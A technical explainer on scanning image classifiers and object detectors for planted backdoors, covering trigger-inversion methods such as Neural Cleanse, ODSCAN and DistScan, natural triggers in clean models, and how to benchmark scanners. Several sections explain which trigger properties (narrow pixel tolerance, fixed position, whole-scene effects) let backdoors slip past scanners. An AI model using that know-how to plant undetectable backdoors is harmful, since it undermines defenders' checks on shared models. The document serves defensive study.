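DeepSweep and TeCo work on incoming images, whereas a scanner inspects the model itself, usually with a few clean images and no example of the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that the most successful scanners in the TrojAI programme arguably used trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model give many clean images the same label. The pattern it finds may look quite different from the attacker's trigger.

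### How Neural Cleanse works

Many later scanners build on Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, or compare themselves with it. In a clean model, it usually takes a large change to turn pictures of every other class into "deer". In a model with the corner-square backdoor, nine pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse looks for that difference:

1. Choose a label $k$ as the suspected target.
2. Start with a random mask $m$ and pattern $p$, and stamp them on clean images in the same way as an attacker would, $(1-m)\,x + m\,p$.
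3. Calculate how a small change in each value of $m$ and $p$ would affect the result, and adjust them all slightly in the helpful direction. Repeat many times.
4. Record the size of the final mask, then do the same for every other label.
5. Flag any label whose mask is abnormally small.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise this objective over the set $X$ of clean images:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\,k\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

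Here $f$ is the model's probabilities, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the probability of label $k$ rises. The second term penalises large masks by adding up the mask values. If its weight $\lambda$ is too low, the mask spreads over the picture for every label, but if it is too high, the mask shrinks away before the pattern works.

Step 5 needs a definition of "abnormally small". Let $s_k$ be the mask size for label $k$ and $\tilde s$ the median size over all labels. The anomaly index is

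$$A_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde s|}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the ten masks for a CIFAR-10 model have sizes 9, 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 61, 64, 70 and 75 (invented numbers), and the smallest is the mask for "deer". The median is 58.5, and the median distance from it is 6. The index for "deer" is $49.5/(1.4826 \times 6)$, or about 5.6, so the scanner flags it. The largest mask has an index of 1.9.

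The cut-off in this example is about 41 pixels. If the search had found only a 45-pixel version of the nine-pixel trigger, the index would have been 1.5 and the model would have passed, even though the backdoor would be just as dangerous. The result depends on the pattern the optimiser finds, which may be much larger than the smallest one that works.

The search also has to run long enough. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the target label's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a scanner from the programme's Purdue team, works on one label at a time. It favours labels whose masks are small or shrinking fast, but makes some choices at random so that it can return to labels whose masks shrink slowly at first. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner. Neural Cleanse took Li and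 colleagues about 30,000 seconds (eight hours) per VGG-19 model and 80,000 seconds (22 hours) per ResNet-34 model.

The objective also assumes that one pattern works on pictures of every class, but some TrojAI triggers work on only one. Among nine equally common classes, even a perfect copy of such a trigger would succeed on about 11% of the images, so the search is unlikely to settle on it. A scanner can search each pair of true and false labels separately, but that takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of the German traffic-sign dataset.

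### Wide and narrow valleys

Step 3 depends on slopes. A search can improve a pattern only if a slightly better pattern gives a slightly lower loss.

Suppose a single number $u$ measures how far the candidate is from the real trigger, and the loss is

$$\ell(u) = 1 - e^{-u^2/(2w^2)}$$

The loss is 0 at the trigger and close to 1 far away from it. The width $w$ corresponds to pixel tolerance: with a large $w$, rough copies of the trigger still lower the loss. The slope is $(u/w^2)\,e^{-u^2/(2w^2)}$, which gives these values:

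| Distance from the trigger | Slope, wide valley ($w = 2$) | Slope, narrow valley ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.0000002 |

Both valleys are equally deep, so both triggers work perfectly. But a search that starts three units away has a clear slope to follow in the first valley and almost none in the second.

Larger steps don't solve the problem. Each step is the slope times a chosen step size, and close to the bottom the search settles only if the step size is below $2w^2$. That limit is 8 for the wide valley and 0.5 for the narrow one. Steps long enough to cross the flat ground can jump over a narrow valley, while short ones may take too long or end in another dip.

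A real search has many more dimensions. Nine colour pixels have 27 values, and if the tolerance is low, most of them have to be nearly right before the loss changes at all. The sketch also leaves out the mask, the other dips and the differences between images, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

### A shift-sensitive trigger that Neural Cleanse removed

Li and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse on the corner square, which is fragile to movement but not to noise. They used the scanner to repair the model, since a defender can retrain a model to ignore the trigger the scanner recovers. They then measured how often the real trigger still worked.

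They then repeated the test with a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger. This is a single faint pattern computed to make a model misclassify many different pictures. They computed it on a clean model and then trained it into another model. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Trigger and network | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Flipped input |
|---|---|---|---|
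| Corner square, VGG-19 | 100 / 91.9 | 0.6 / 83.3 | 1.1 / 91.0 |
| Corner square, ResNet-34 | 100 / 94.1 | 0.7 / 91.4 | 0.8 / 93.6 |
| Universal perturbation, VGG-19 | 100 / 89.9 | 100 / 48.0 | 3.6 / 88.9 |
| Universal perturbation, ResNet-34 | 100 / 93.9 | 100 / 73.3 | 0.7 / 93.6 |

Neural Cleanse removed the corner square even though the square hardly worked anywhere else in the picture. This is probably because the mask covers all 1,024 pixels, so the search can build its pattern in the corner where the square works, and the search doesn't flip or shift the images. Li and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the search objective.

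Neural Cleanse failed against the universal perturbation trigger. Its repair reduced VGG-19's accuracy by nearly half and did not weaken the backdoor, which suggests that it had trained the model to ignore the wrong pattern. Flipping the input disabled the same trigger with almost no loss of accuracy.

Flipping disabled both triggers but the scanner missed only one, so fragility to flipping doesn't by itself explain the miss. Li and colleagues suspect the scanner missed the perturbation because noise is harder to reconstruct than a compact square. The scanner's size penalty could also matter, since it favors a nine-pixel trigger over one that covers the whole picture. The perturbation also began as an adversarial pattern, so the backdoor may use some of the same features as ordinary classification. Any of these could explain the miss, and the experiment didn't measure the perturbation's pixel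 tolerance.

### When the pixel values have to be nearly exact

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that Neural Cleanse generally detected backdoors with high pixel tolerance more easily than those with low tolerance. The attacks also differ in trigger size and form, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerance.

Reese and colleagues give a theoretical argument that supports the same conclusion. They treat a backdoor as easier to detect when the backdoored model's behaviour is statistically further from a clean model's. If slight variations of the trigger also work, more inputs activate the backdoor, which raises the limit on that distance. The argument isn't specific to gradient search, though, and a large distance doesn't guarantee that a given scanner will find the trigger.

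A search can fail to recover a trigger even when it is given the trigger's position, as one object detector case shows. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on a TrojAI model whose trigger was a small grey triangle. They gave the search the triangle's true position, its size and the target label, so it only had to find the shape and colours. The pattern it returned hardly ever worked. When they restricted the mask to polygons and let the search adjust the corners, it found a pattern that closely resembled the triangle and worked on every test image.

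So the search failed even though it covered exactly the right place. Cheng and colleagues blame the trigger's specificity, since only a pattern very close to the real triangle activates the backdoor. They add that detectors have a more rugged loss than classifiers, which probably made the search harder. Restricting the search to one family of shapes helped because it removed most of the wrong answers, but this works only if the defender guesses the right family.

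A tester who planted the backdoor can find out why a scanner missed it by making the search progressively harder:

| Starting point | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The real mask and pattern | The objective itself rejects the trigger, for example because the mask is too large |
| The real mask, random pattern | The pixel values are hard to find, as with low tolerance |
| Random mask and pattern | The search can't find the right place or shape |

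Each run needs several random starts, because one failure may be bad luck. If only the last version fails, a longer search or a better rule about shapes may be enough. If the second version also fails, more time on the same search probably won't help much.

### Searching beyond patches

A mask and a pattern describe a sticker well and a colour filter badly. A sepia filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's own colour, so no fixed pattern reproduces it on all pictures. UNICORN, a scanner that Reese and colleagues describe, also searches for a representation of the picture in which the trigger is a simple replacement:

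$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x) + m\,p\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the picture into another form, such as frequencies, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. UNICORN optimises $\phi$ together with the mask and the pattern. If $\phi$ changes nothing, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's.

In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average. This is good evidence that it can find working patterns in backdoored models. But the figure isn't a detection rate, because such a flexible search may also find working patterns in clean models. UNICORN adds constraints on the model's internal activity to limit this.

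*BEAGLE* (2023), by some of the researchers behind *ODSCAN*, is a forensic method that starts from a few captured images containing real triggers. It separates each image into a clean picture and a trigger, then builds scanners for other backdoors of the same type. The defender doesn't have to guess what form a trigger takes, but the method can't help a buyer who has never captured a triggered image.

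Other scanners narrow the search instead. TopoTrigger, from SRI's team in TrojAI, favours patterns made of few connected pieces and runs several times to collect different candidates. This preference helps it find sticker triggers but would make scattered noise harder to recover.

These choices matter a good deal in practice, as the AUC scores of three TrojAI teams show. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for TeCo, applied here to whole models. All entries are for inversion-based scanners, and a dash means Reese and colleagues list no result.

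| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

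In the same round, one inversion scanner could score 0.93 and another 0.61, so reporting that "trigger inversion missed it" is of little use unless the tester names the method. The Indiana team's probabilities were also badly off in August 2020. Their cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 they would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

The scanners scored well, but their scores probably overstate how well they would work for a buyer with one suspicious download. TrojAI gave the teams example models from each round to develop their scanners on, and such a buyer would have nothing comparable. Reese and colleagues say that inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the programme's rounds, but not in the others.

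They also warn that inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small, either in pixels or in the features the model computes from them, and that it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. The last weakness is consistent with Wenger and colleagues' results on face models, where the triggers were worn objects and Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoors.

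### Scanners that move the candidate around

Neural Cleanse can find a position-bound trigger because it keeps each candidate pattern in one place during the search. A scanner that stamps each candidate at many positions lacks this advantage. If the real trigger works at only a fraction $q$ of the positions, even a perfect copy succeeds only a fraction $q$ of the time. The signal guiding the search is also weaker, because most of the stamped images give no information about whether the pattern is right.

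ODSCAN is a scanner of this type, built for object detectors. Detectors need a different search because they make so many predictions at once. A detector called SSD considers 8,732 boxes in a picture 300 pixels wide, and the trigger might relabel, hide or shift any of them. Neural Cleanse, adapted to this task, took about 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes in one of its rounds. ODSCAN narrows the search as follows:

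1. Stamp random patches on and near objects, and see which false labels gain the most. Keep the five most promising pairs of true and false labels.
2. For each pair, optimise a small polygon-shaped patch, stamped on or around objects with the true label, to push the boxes towards the false one.
3. After a while, concentrate on the boxes where the false label has gained the most confidence.
4. Flag the model if the patch works on at least 60% of the images and the average confidence is at least 0.8.

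Step 2 relies on an observation that Cheng and colleagues call locality. In one TrojAI model, the trigger changed an object's label when it was close to the object but not when it was far away. They saw this in many of the models, and where a distant trigger worked, a close one did too. Sensitivity to position therefore helps ODSCAN narrow down where to search, as long as it depends on the distance between the trigger and the object.

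A scanner that places its patch on objects can miss a trigger tied to one place in the frame. Objects appear all over the picture, so the patch will seldom land in, say, the top left corner. A scanner that stamped an exact copy of *DETOUR*'s corner-trained patch everywhere would measure a success rate of 21%, well below a 60% threshold, and pass the model.

This is a prediction from the design, and the available results don't settle it. The most relevant test used BadDet's global attack, in which one trigger relabels every object in the picture. Cheng and colleagues' example shows the trigger in the top left corner, and ODSCAN caught 29 of 30 models with this attack, with no false alarms. But if those triggers also worked near the objects, the test doesn't show whether ODSCAN can find triggers that work only in the corner.

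A defender can cover this gap by running a separate search at each position in a fixed grid, but this is slow. ODSCAN takes about seven minutes per model, so a ten-by-ten grid would take about 12 hours if each search took as long as a normal scan. A mask over the whole picture avoids the grid but loses the restriction to small polygons that helped with the grey triangle.

On the TrojAI models, ODSCAN caught 95% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean models, while the adapted Neural Cleanse caught 35% and wrongly flagged 20%. Cheng and colleagues picked the best threshold for each of the other scanners after seeing the results, so poor thresholds don't explain the gap. But those scanners were built for classifiers, and four of the six scanners in the comparison had to run a far larger search than they were designed for.

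ODSCAN did least well on attacks that make the detector report an imaginary object at the trigger, catching 14 of 16. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to more complex triggers, which the random patches in step 1 may not resemble closely enough for the scanner to pick the right label. With only two misses, this explanation is a guess, but it shows how a scanner can fail before the main search begins.

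### Triggers that affect the whole scene

ODSCAN can also miss triggers for the opposite reason, because they work too widely. In an attack called Detector Collapse, one trigger causes errors across the entire picture, wherever the trigger is and whatever the objects are. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that this defeats ODSCAN's first step, which looks for one true label turning into one false label near an object, because the attack has no such pair.

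Their alternative, DistScan, checks for a backdoor without searching for its trigger. A detector makes many rough predictions and discards most of them before it outputs its final boxes. DistScan counts the labels among the rough predictions on clean pictures and compares each label's share with its share in the training data. The shares should be similar in a clean model. Wang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts the predicted shares even when no trigger is present.

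If $B_c$ is the share of rough predictions with label $c$, $R_c$ is that label's share of the training objects, and $M_c$ is the average of the two, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \log_2 \frac{B_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \log_2 \frac{R_c}{M_c}$$

The score is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. DistScan flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold. The calculation does not use the trigger's position or its pixel tolerance.

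DistScan classified 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models with an average accuracy of 97%, 27 percentage points higher than the best existing method that could run on them. Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on those same models, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. They also kept only the backdoors that reduced the detector's performance to almost nothing when the trigger appeared. The three attacks they tested all affect the whole scene, and a backdoor that relabels one kind of object might shift the shares much less.

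DistScan needs less access than most scanners, since the defender doesn't have to see the model's weights. The defender does need the rough predictions, which a finished product may not expose, and the number of training objects with each label. If the seller supplies those counts, the scan depends on the seller reporting them accurately.

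## Checking what a scanner reports

When a scanner based on trigger inversion flags a model, it also returns a suspected target label and the pattern it found, called the recovered trigger. The defender can test this pattern like any other trigger, but the scanner may have flagged a model that no one attacked.

### Testing a recovered trigger

1. Stamp the pattern on new images, none from the target class. The scanner may have fitted it to only a hundred or so. Round the pattern to whole brightness levels first, because an image file can't store the fractional values an optimiser uses. Record success for each true class, since some backdoors work on only one.
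2. Shift the pattern in one-pixel steps and rescale it, using the procedure for digital transformation tests but leaving the picture underneath unaltered.
3. Put the pattern back in its place and vary its pixel values, for example by lowering its contrast or adding stronger and stronger noise.
4. Try the pattern on a clean model with the same design and training data, then run the whole scan on that model too.
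5. Repeat the search on the suspect model from several new random starting points.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Fails on new images | The search fitted its own images, so a longer search with more images is worth running |
| Works on new images | Someone could exploit this weakness, whatever caused it |
| Fails after a small shift | The pattern depends on its position, as a static trigger does |
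| Survives shifts and rescaling | A movable sticker might exploit the weakness |
| Survives large pixel changes | A printed copy has a better chance of working |
| Works on the clean model too | The training data probably caused the weakness |
| Fails on the clean model | Weak evidence of tampering |
| New searches give the same label | The label is a stable weak point of this model |
| New searches give different labels | The first alarm may have been chance, or there may be several backdoors |

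The shift test doesn't show whether a pattern is a real backdoor trigger. A defender who dismisses a pattern because it fails two pixels away could miss a real backdoor, since the corner square was a real trigger and failed that way. Survival doesn't prove tampering either, because the "toaster" patch tolerated movement on a classifier with no backdoor. The test is still useful for judging how someone might exploit the pattern and whether moving the input would stop the attack.

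The pixel test measures how much change the recovered trigger tolerates, not how much the attacker's does. The recovered trigger may tolerate more, because a gradient search is more likely to end in a wide region of low loss than in a narrow one.

Scanning several clean models makes the fourth check much stronger. Suppose the suspect's recovered trigger is smaller than those from 19 clean models. If the suspect were also clean, it would rank first with probability 1/20, or 5%. With $k$ clean models the probability is $1/(k+1)$, so with three it is 25%. This calculation applies to one suspect chosen in advance. Anyone who scans thousands of models will find many clean ones that rank first by chance.

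### Triggers in clean models

Clean models often contain working triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco" (another bird) when they had a patch 25 pixels wide in the top left corner. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In one early TrojAI round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors like this that were hard to tell from planted ones.

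A scanner can report a backdoor in a clean model when two of the model's classes look alike. One of the clean TrojAI models had to distinguish two synthetic signs, both blue octagons, by a small symbol in the middle. The scanner ABS recovered a pattern that looked like the symbol and reported a backdoor. Misleading training data can also cause false alarms, as in Reese and colleagues' example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

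EX-RAY is an extra check for separating natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds a small set of internal features that distinguish the original class from the target class. Swapping the values of these features between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. It then finds the features that distinguish images of the original class with the recovered trigger from those without it. If the two sets of features largely overlap, the trigger probably consists of ordinary differences between the classes. The check removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. It can wrongly dismiss a planted trigger that uses the target class's own features.

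In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the broadest count of natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse computer code. Using 20 published attacks as a guide to what triggers can look like, they found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. The scanners Neural Cleanse, ABS and DualTanh found 24, 53 and 65 respectively, all of them patches.

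For 20 CIFAR-10 models, they report the highest success rate their search reached with each kind of trigger. These are the averages over the models:

| Kind of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | 88% |
| Patch whose pattern and place vary with the image | 84% |
| Faint pattern blended over the picture | 86% |
| Reflection of another scene | 80% |
| Colour filter | 68% |
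| Half of the picture replaced by another class | 100% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 32% |

The total of 315 depends on how large a change counts as a trigger. Tao and colleagues accepted any change no larger than the corresponding planted trigger, so for one attack the limit was half the picture. They concede that success at that size is unsurprising. The small patches are more worrying. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one clean ImageNet model assign the same label to 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures. A planted patch they use for comparison covered nearly five times that patch's area.

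Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. That's reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the model on a door lock, but someone deciding whether to trust the supplier still needs to know if the backdoor was planted.

Trying the pattern on other clean models can help show whether it is a natural trigger or a planted one. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. A planted trigger usually does nothing in a clean model. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested their attacks' triggers on clean CIFAR-10 models. The models predicted the target label about 10% of the time, which is chance.

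A pattern that works on the clean model is therefore probably natural. Failure is less informative, because a scanner fits its pattern to one model, while Tao and colleagues fitted theirs to three so that they wouldn't depend on one. Even retraining the same network with a smaller batch size cut the success of their natural triggers by about 20%. A recovered trigger could fail on a clean model just because the two models were trained differently, so the defender should also compare the results of complete scans.

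### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The recovered trigger may also be one of several that activate a planted backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made new triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data. They made the suspect classifier less sensitive to noise by adding random noise to its input, removing it with a denoiser and taking the most common label over many repeats. They then computed adversarial images for this smoothed classifier. On backdoored models, these images often contained dense coloured blotches, which a person could crop out or copy as a plain coloured patch to use as a new trigger.

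Patches taken from a handful of images worked on many others, sometimes better than the attacker's own trigger. The same method did not break clean classifiers, so the patches weren't just ordinary adversarial ones. But the method covers only patch triggers, and a person has to pick out the blotches. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour experts like themselves.

Abad and colleagues give a more general argument for why such triggers exist. An attacker who wants a trigger to survive compression or resizing needs the backdoor to respond after most small changes to the stamped image $S(x)$. In symbols, for a random change $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$,

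$$\Pr\left[f(S(x)+\delta)=y_t\right] \ge 1-\eta$$

where $\eta$ is small. Each change that leaves the target label in place gives another working trigger, so a robust trigger always has many near copies.

The model should also keep its correct label after most small changes to a clean image. Abad and colleagues argue that this is consistent with a faint trigger, itself a small change, switching the label to the target when added and back when subtracted, because robustness has to hold only for most small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A random change as strong as the trigger typically has only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2%, of its strength in the trigger's direction, so almost no random change adds or cancels the trigger.

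The argument's scope depends on what counts as a small change. It holds for the corner square under noise but not under movement, because a two-pixel shift replaces most of the square's pixels. It doesn't hold at all for a trigger with very low pixel tolerance. Near copies are also not very interesting to a defender, who wants to know whether quite different patterns work too.

Abad and colleagues compared the internal features of clean and stamped images and took the average difference as a "backdoor direction". They then altered each image, by at most 32 brightness levels per colour value, to raise the target label's probability and move its features in that direction. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose original trigger was a white corner square, the altered images got the target label 99.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the square.

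### Why removing one trigger may not be enough

They ran the same attack on models repaired with two published methods. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons. NAD retrains it to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean model. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent on the repaired CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, first for the original trigger and then for the alternatives.

| Original trigger | After BAN | After NAD |
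|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 12 / 81 | 9 / 63 |
| Faint blended picture | 9 / 87 | 8 / 79 |
| Warping | 9 / 82 | 10 / 68 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 21 / 74 | 10 / 85 |

A tester who measured only the original trigger would have judged most of these repairs successful. Abad and colleagues also retrained models on images with the original trigger and correct labels, as a defender might after recovering it. This brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance in most cases, but alternative triggers often still worked. They argue that retraining breaks the link between one pattern and the internal features that lead to the target label, while the last layer still responds to those features, so any other pattern that produces them also leads to the target label.

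The results are weaker evidence than they look, because Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every picture. This makes the alternative triggers much like ordinary adversarial examples, which also fool clean models. On the unrepaired model with the corner square, a standard adversarial attack that didn't use the backdoor direction reached the target label 98% of the time with changes of only eight levels. The clean-model test used the original triggers, and the paper doesn't report running either attack on a clean model. Moving features in the backdoor direction doesn't distinguish the alternatives from ordinary adversarial examples, because that direction raises the target label's score, which any successful attack must also do.

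Sun and colleagues' patches are better evidence that one backdoor can have several reusable triggers, because a single patch worked on many images and clean models resisted the method. However the dispute is settled, a defender should run the same search for alternative triggers on the model before repair, on the repaired model and on a clean model. If the repaired model is still much easier to fool than the clean one, part of the backdoor probably remains.

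Defenders should also scan the model again afterward, in case the first scan recovered the wrong pattern, as Neural Cleanse seems to have done with the universal perturbation. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem and say defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### Naming a physical trigger

A recovered trigger is often a smudge of colours that tells a guard at a door nothing about what to look for. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, turn the smudge into the name of an object in two stages:

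1. Search for a pattern that sends clean faces to the target label, with penalties that keep it compact and limit the number of edges.
2. Compare the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats, masks and sunglasses in several colours. Find the position and size at which each accessory matches best, paste it there on test faces, and rank the accessories by how often they produce the target label.

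The two-stage method was tested on 50 backdoored networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. It ranked the right type and colour of object among the top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every object at many positions and sizes. That difference is only nine networks, but it grew when 101 unrelated objects were added to the collection, with the two-stage method succeeding for 68% of networks and brute force for 38%. For triggers that needed two objects at once, the two-stage method identified the right pair in two of ten cases and brute force in none.

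The method found a working trigger more often than it found the attacker's actual trigger. In 92% of the single-object cases, the best object fooled the network more than 80% of the time. A red hat might work almost as well as the attacker's red mask. Finding the hat is still useful to the guard, but it doesn't identify what the attacker planned to wear.

As a scanner, the method raised too many false alarms. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it had a true-positive rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 50%. Because only ten clean networks were tested, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is wide, at about 24% to 76%. Raj and colleagues suggest that the five clean networks it flagged had unintended backdoors, which is plausible given how common natural triggers are. They also added every accessory to the images in software, so a suspected object still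 needs to be tested by putting a real copy in front of a camera.

### When the scan finds nothing

A report of "no backdoor found" means little unless it lists the triggers the scan could have found. *BEAGLE* tested inversion methods on attacks from the TrojAI vision rounds and on image warping, and showed that a method that works against one attack may fail against another. In its comparison, ABS needed different settings for patches and filters, so a buyer who receives only the patch result still doesn't know whether the model has a filter backdoor.

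The scanner's limit on trigger size matters as much as the trigger's form. In the TrojAI round that EX-RAY examined, the polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scan limited to 400 pixels could miss the larger ones. Raising the limit to 3,200 produced many false positives, with ABS flagging more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

A statement for a negative scan might look like this. The entries are invented, and the 41-pixel limit comes from the earlier example of ten mask sizes.

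| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search | Neural Cleanse, all ten target labels |
| Clean images and random starts | 100 images, five starts |
| Trigger form | One pattern in the same place on every image |
| Largest mask that would raise an alarm | 41 of 1,024 pixels |
| Detection, triggers with high pixel tolerance | 18 of 20 test models |
| Detection, triggers with low pixel tolerance | 8 of 20 test models |
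| False alarms | 5 of 100 clean test models |
| Not tested | Filters, warping, triggers for one class, triggers that need two objects |

### Benchmarking on tolerant and narrow triggers

The tester has to measure the two detection rates in that table on models they backdoored themselves. They train these models with the same design as the suspect, and add random noise to the trigger in some of the training runs, which should make those backdoors more tolerant of changes to the trigger. They keep the trigger's size, its position and the fraction of training data containing it the same in both groups. Otherwise the scanner may find one group more easily because its triggers are smaller.

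The tester next measures how narrow a backdoor each model learned by adding noise to only the trigger's pixels and recording the noise level at which attack success falls to half its original value. The tester then groups the models using limits fixed in advance, say 10 brightness levels for narrow and 40 for tolerant. Every trigger should work well when unaltered, or the tester will confuse narrow backdoors with weak ones.

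Sensitivity to position should be tested in separate groups, because it may defeat only some scanners. Combining the two properties gives four groups, and a scanner could do well on three and badly on the fourth.

With 20 models per group, 18 detections give a 95% interval for the detection rate of about 70% to 97%, and eight give 22% to 61%. This sample size is enough to show a difference, but not to measure it precisely. The tester should set the scanner's threshold on separate models.

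Groups are still needed when a benchmark is large. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner on more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 20 kinds of trigger, 12 network designs and four datasets. The scanner checks the last layer's weights for anomalies, needs no images and takes about a millisecond per model. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones.

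The benchmark is unusually broad because its triggers varied in location, colour, texture, shape and size, but that list doesn't include pixel tolerance. If 250 of 5,000 models had narrow triggers, missing half of them would lower a scanner's overall detection rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

### How many backdoors get through

Suppose a model-sharing site scans 1,000 models, of which 20 have a backdoor. The scanner has a false-positive rate of 5%, and detects 90% of tolerant triggers and 40% of narrow ones. (All these figures are invented.) The 980 clean models produce 49 false alarms whatever the triggers are like. The rest depends on the mix:

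| Triggers | Caught | Missed | True alarms | Backdoored among models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tolerant | 18 | 2 | 18 of 67 (27%) | 2 of 933 (0.2%) |
| Half narrow | 13 | 7 | 13 of 62 (21%) | 7 of 938 (0.7%) |
| All narrow | 8 | 12 | 8 of 57 (14%) | 12 of 943 (1.3%) |

For other numbers, let $\pi$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $F$ the false-positive rate, $w$ the share of backdoors with narrow triggers, and $d_n$ and $d_t$ the detection rates for narrow and tolerant ones. The overall detection rate is $D = w\,d_n + (1-w)\,d_t$, and the share of alarms that are true is

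$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

When half the triggers are narrow, the site misses seven backdoors instead of two, but the share of true alarms falls only from 27% to 21%, so staff who follow up every alarm would hardly notice the change. The site can't count the misses directly, and an attacker who knows which scanner it uses may choose a narrow trigger on purpose. It is therefore safer to plan with the detection rate for narrow triggers.

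Checking the triggers a scanner recovers can reduce false alarms. Suppose a follow-up check removes 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, roughly in line with EX-RAY's results. If half the triggers are narrow, about 12 of the remaining 22 alarms would be real, or 54%, but missed backdoors would rise from seven to about eight.

To catch more of them, the site has to run a different kind of scanner on the models that passed. A scanner that examines weights is a natural choice because it doesn't have to find the trigger's pixels, but the site should benchmark it on narrow triggers first. At the false-positive rate Yu and colleagues report, it would add about nine false alarms.
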